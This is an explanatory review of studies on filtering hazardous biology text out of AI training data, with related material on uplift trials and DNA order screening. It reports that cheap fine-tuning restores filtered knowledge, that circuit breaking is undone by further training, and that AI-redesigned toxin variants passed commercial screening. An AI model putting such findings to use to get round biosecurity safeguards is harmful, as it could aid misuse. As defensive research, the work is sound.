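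The best evidence comes from comparing models trained with and without the hazardous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for text about biological threats, using models with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. They had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their stronger filter removed any document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the web pages. A weaker version sent those documents to a classifier and restored the ones it judged harmless.

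To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, and three other models scored 50–55% when shown only the answer options. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, leaving 868.

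The researchers also used a harder format that doesn't show the model the options side by side. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and uses MMLU to measure general knowledge.

| Training data | Options shown together | Options scored separately | General knowledge |
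|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Filtered (four versions) | 34.0–36.8 | 24.4–26.8 | 43.2–44.8 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing when it scored each answer separately, but only 35% to 50% when the options appeared together. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the filtered models' lower scores, because further training on nearly 100,000 documents containing such questions raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models by the same two points.

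On a multiple-choice test, a model can rule out some options using ordinary biology or common habits of question writers. Two models trained on filtered data scored 49% and 57% on the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues dropped. Some of the ability that remains after filtering is therefore test-taking skill, a form of derivation that isn't dangerous.

The near-chance scores in the harder format show that the unfiltered model needed the removed text. The model may have recited that text or reasoned from specialized facts in it, and the scores can't distinguish the two because the filter removed the material for both. Separating them would require removing only the documents that state an answer and keeping the rest of the field's literature. That is difficult with WMDP-Bio, whose creators have not published which paper each question came from.

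The unfiltered model was also less capable than other open models of its size, and it answered only 43% of the 868 questions correctly even when shown the answer options. Such a weak model can derive very little, so the experiment is much better evidence about recall than about what a capable reasoning model could work out from the remaining text.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models with and without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the advantage over guessing. It caused no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities.

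Another of their filters failed. A prompted version of Claude did best when they compared classifiers on documents written by a language model. But when they used it as a second check on the first classifier's decisions, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, which is the same problem as badly matched controls in a membership test.

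### Larger models

A more capable model might work out for itself what a filter removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for this by filtering out medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to keep the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some filters removed whole documents, and others removed only the medical tokens within them.

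Models can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages, although its training data were meant to be English. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a page containing such a fragment or remove the entire page.

With token filtering, the largest model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

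That last result is encouraging, but the filtered models improved too. The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. If an ability becomes dangerous at some fixed level, a large enough filtered model could still reach that level, though later and at greater expense. Predicting medical text also depends heavily on vocabulary, so a model could do badly at it and still be able to reason about disease from general biology.

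Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring derivation in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, roughly as a language model learns from text. They trained some of these models without viral proteins, then tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, scoring the rankings by their correlation with laboratory measurements.

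Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071, or 36% as much, for the filtered models, which had never trained on a viral protein. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered models. So about a third of the gain on viral proteins came from general patterns learned from other proteins, and the rest depended on the viral data.

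The 36% estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 13% to 60%. The filter also left in proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral ones. These are the equivalent of near-duplicates, so some of the carry-over may not be derivation. The estimate is also an average. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and filtering made almost no difference for some others.

Developers also choose how much training data to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. But broad filters also remove useful science. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only biology articles from Wikipedia with one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The paper's own method confines unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can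 delete. For the same loss of other knowledge, this method removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

### Putting the knowledge back

Fine-tuning can also help show whether a model lacks knowledge or has it but doesn't output it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous topics scramble its internal processing. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, unrelated to the hazardous topics, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This suggests that the circuit-broken models still had the knowledge and that the filtered models had never learned it.

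The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related papers far better than other safeguards have, but this resistance is still cheap to overcome. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such run at about $50, and restored their own largest model's performance on viral proteins for at most about $80. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be a bigger obstacle than the computing. Creating the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

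A user may not need to fine-tune a filtered model if they have the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for anyone with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

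Filtering therefore removed stored facts but left the model able to read and use facts given in the prompt. But these questions test reading comprehension, and answering them correctly is closer to copying from the prompt than to working something out. A test of derivation would replace the abstract with textbook background that omits the answer, then check whether the filtered model could still work it out.

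Circuit breaking made models fail on the questions even when they were given the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

### Help beyond a search engine

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find hazardous text with a search tool, a person could probably find it with the same tool. How much a model adds to what people can already do, often called uplift, is separate from whether it copied. A model that recites an obscure paper may save someone weeks of searching, and an answer that it derived from first principles may already be on the first page of search results.

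*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind of help in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that modeled work with viruses. Half could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all the tasks in the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group. So few people finished that the comparison is weak. The difference was well within chance, and the data are compatible with the models lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points or raising it by about six.

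A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, suggests that the models' mistakes were part of the reason. It drew on participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis had credited 56 of the 77 people in the language-model group with passing a planning step that needed no laboratory skill, but only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial probably understates what newer models can do.

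On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did even better than the novices using them.

Neither study can show whether the models recalled their advice or worked it out, because the researchers scored only what people achieved with it. A participant's experiment can fail in the same way whether the model recalled a protocol incorrectly or reasoned badly.

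### Screening DNA orders

Before filling an order, companies that make DNA check it for danger by comparing it with known sequences from toxins and disease-causing organisms, much as plagiarism software compares an essay with existing texts. This method works only if dangerous orders resemble the known sequences.

AI protein design tools weaken that assumption because they can substantially change a protein's sequence with the aim of preserving its function. In a small 2023 pilot, researchers sent redesigned versions of a known toxin to four DNA companies. Nearly all passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

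*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger test, run with the companies' cooperation. The researchers created more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, heise online reports. Thousands got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The researchers and the companies then updated the software, and in a second trial it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. That figure is not directly comparable with the thousands of earlier misses, which include variants of every kind.

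All the variants derived from known proteins, so each time screening missed one, it failed to detect both copying and danger. The variants resemble paraphrases, which keep a text's meaning but change its wording. However, the researchers did not make the proteins, and some of the variants that passed screening might not work. A similarity score cannot show whether a variant works, because how alike two proteins look does not determine whether they behave alike.

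A more sensitive search can also produce more false alarms. Suppose that ten of every million orders are dangerous, and that a system catches 97% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (The 1% and the number of dangerous orders are invented.) It would flag about 10,000 harmless orders along with about ten dangerous ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right. A flag would be far too weak to justify accusing a customer, but it could justify having a person look at the order.

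Checking a model's answers for overlap with a list of hazardous documents would catch recitation but miss paraphrases and answers the model derived independently. A system meant to prevent harm has to assess what an answer would enable someone to do.

### Why hazardous text lacks a matched comparison

No published study appears to compare a model's behavior on hazardous training passages with its behavior on similar unseen ones, as the conformal test would require. The filtering experiments instead compare models, and they measure whether answers are correct, not whether they came from a particular document.

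*Bergson* (2026), which introduces software for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, comes closest. Its developers fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on mostly hazard-related papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's prediction error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. The estimates clearly identify text that affects the model's performance. But random tokens include many ordinary words, so removing equally technical tokens with low estimated influence would have been a stricter control. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model recites the influential text or reasons from it.

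A strict version of the conformal test needs about a thousand unseen control passages that resemble the hazardous one. Few people publish such material, and commissioning it would create the hazard the research is meant to reduce. New papers on harmless topics in the same field are safer controls, but they match the hazardous passage less closely.

Limited access to the training text is another obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, and researchers must apply for access to the collection of papers behind WMDP-Bio. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from checking whether a supposedly unseen passage has a near-duplicate in the training data. A developer or government institute with access could run the comparison privately and publish only the design and error rates.

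Paraphrase makes the scoring difficult. A test for exact wording would miss a model that had memorized a procedure and described it in new words. A test that compares meaning can mistake independent work for copying, because two experts who independently describe a working procedure will agree on much of it. As in the dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery, a shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be better evidence of copying than a shared correct step.

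Researchers could first try the whole comparison on medicine, which Rathi and Radford used as a stand-in, because thousands of harmless new medical papers are available as controls. The error rates might not carry over to hazardous text, but researchers would learn whether a test can tell recall from derivation in a technical field at all.

The two possible mistakes are also not equally harmful. Suppose that a model gives 100 hazardous answers from memory and derives another 100, and that a test catches half of the recalled answers and wrongly labels 5% of the derived ones as copied. It labels 55 answers as copied, including five that the model derived. A developer who removes the apparent sources of all 55 may wrongly believe that the model can no longer produce those five. The test also misses 50 recalled answers, and the developer may remove far more science than necessary to prevent them.

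The more dangerous mistake is fairly easy to catch. The developer can ask the retrained model for the same information in several ways, with and without search tools, and see whether the model can still supply it.
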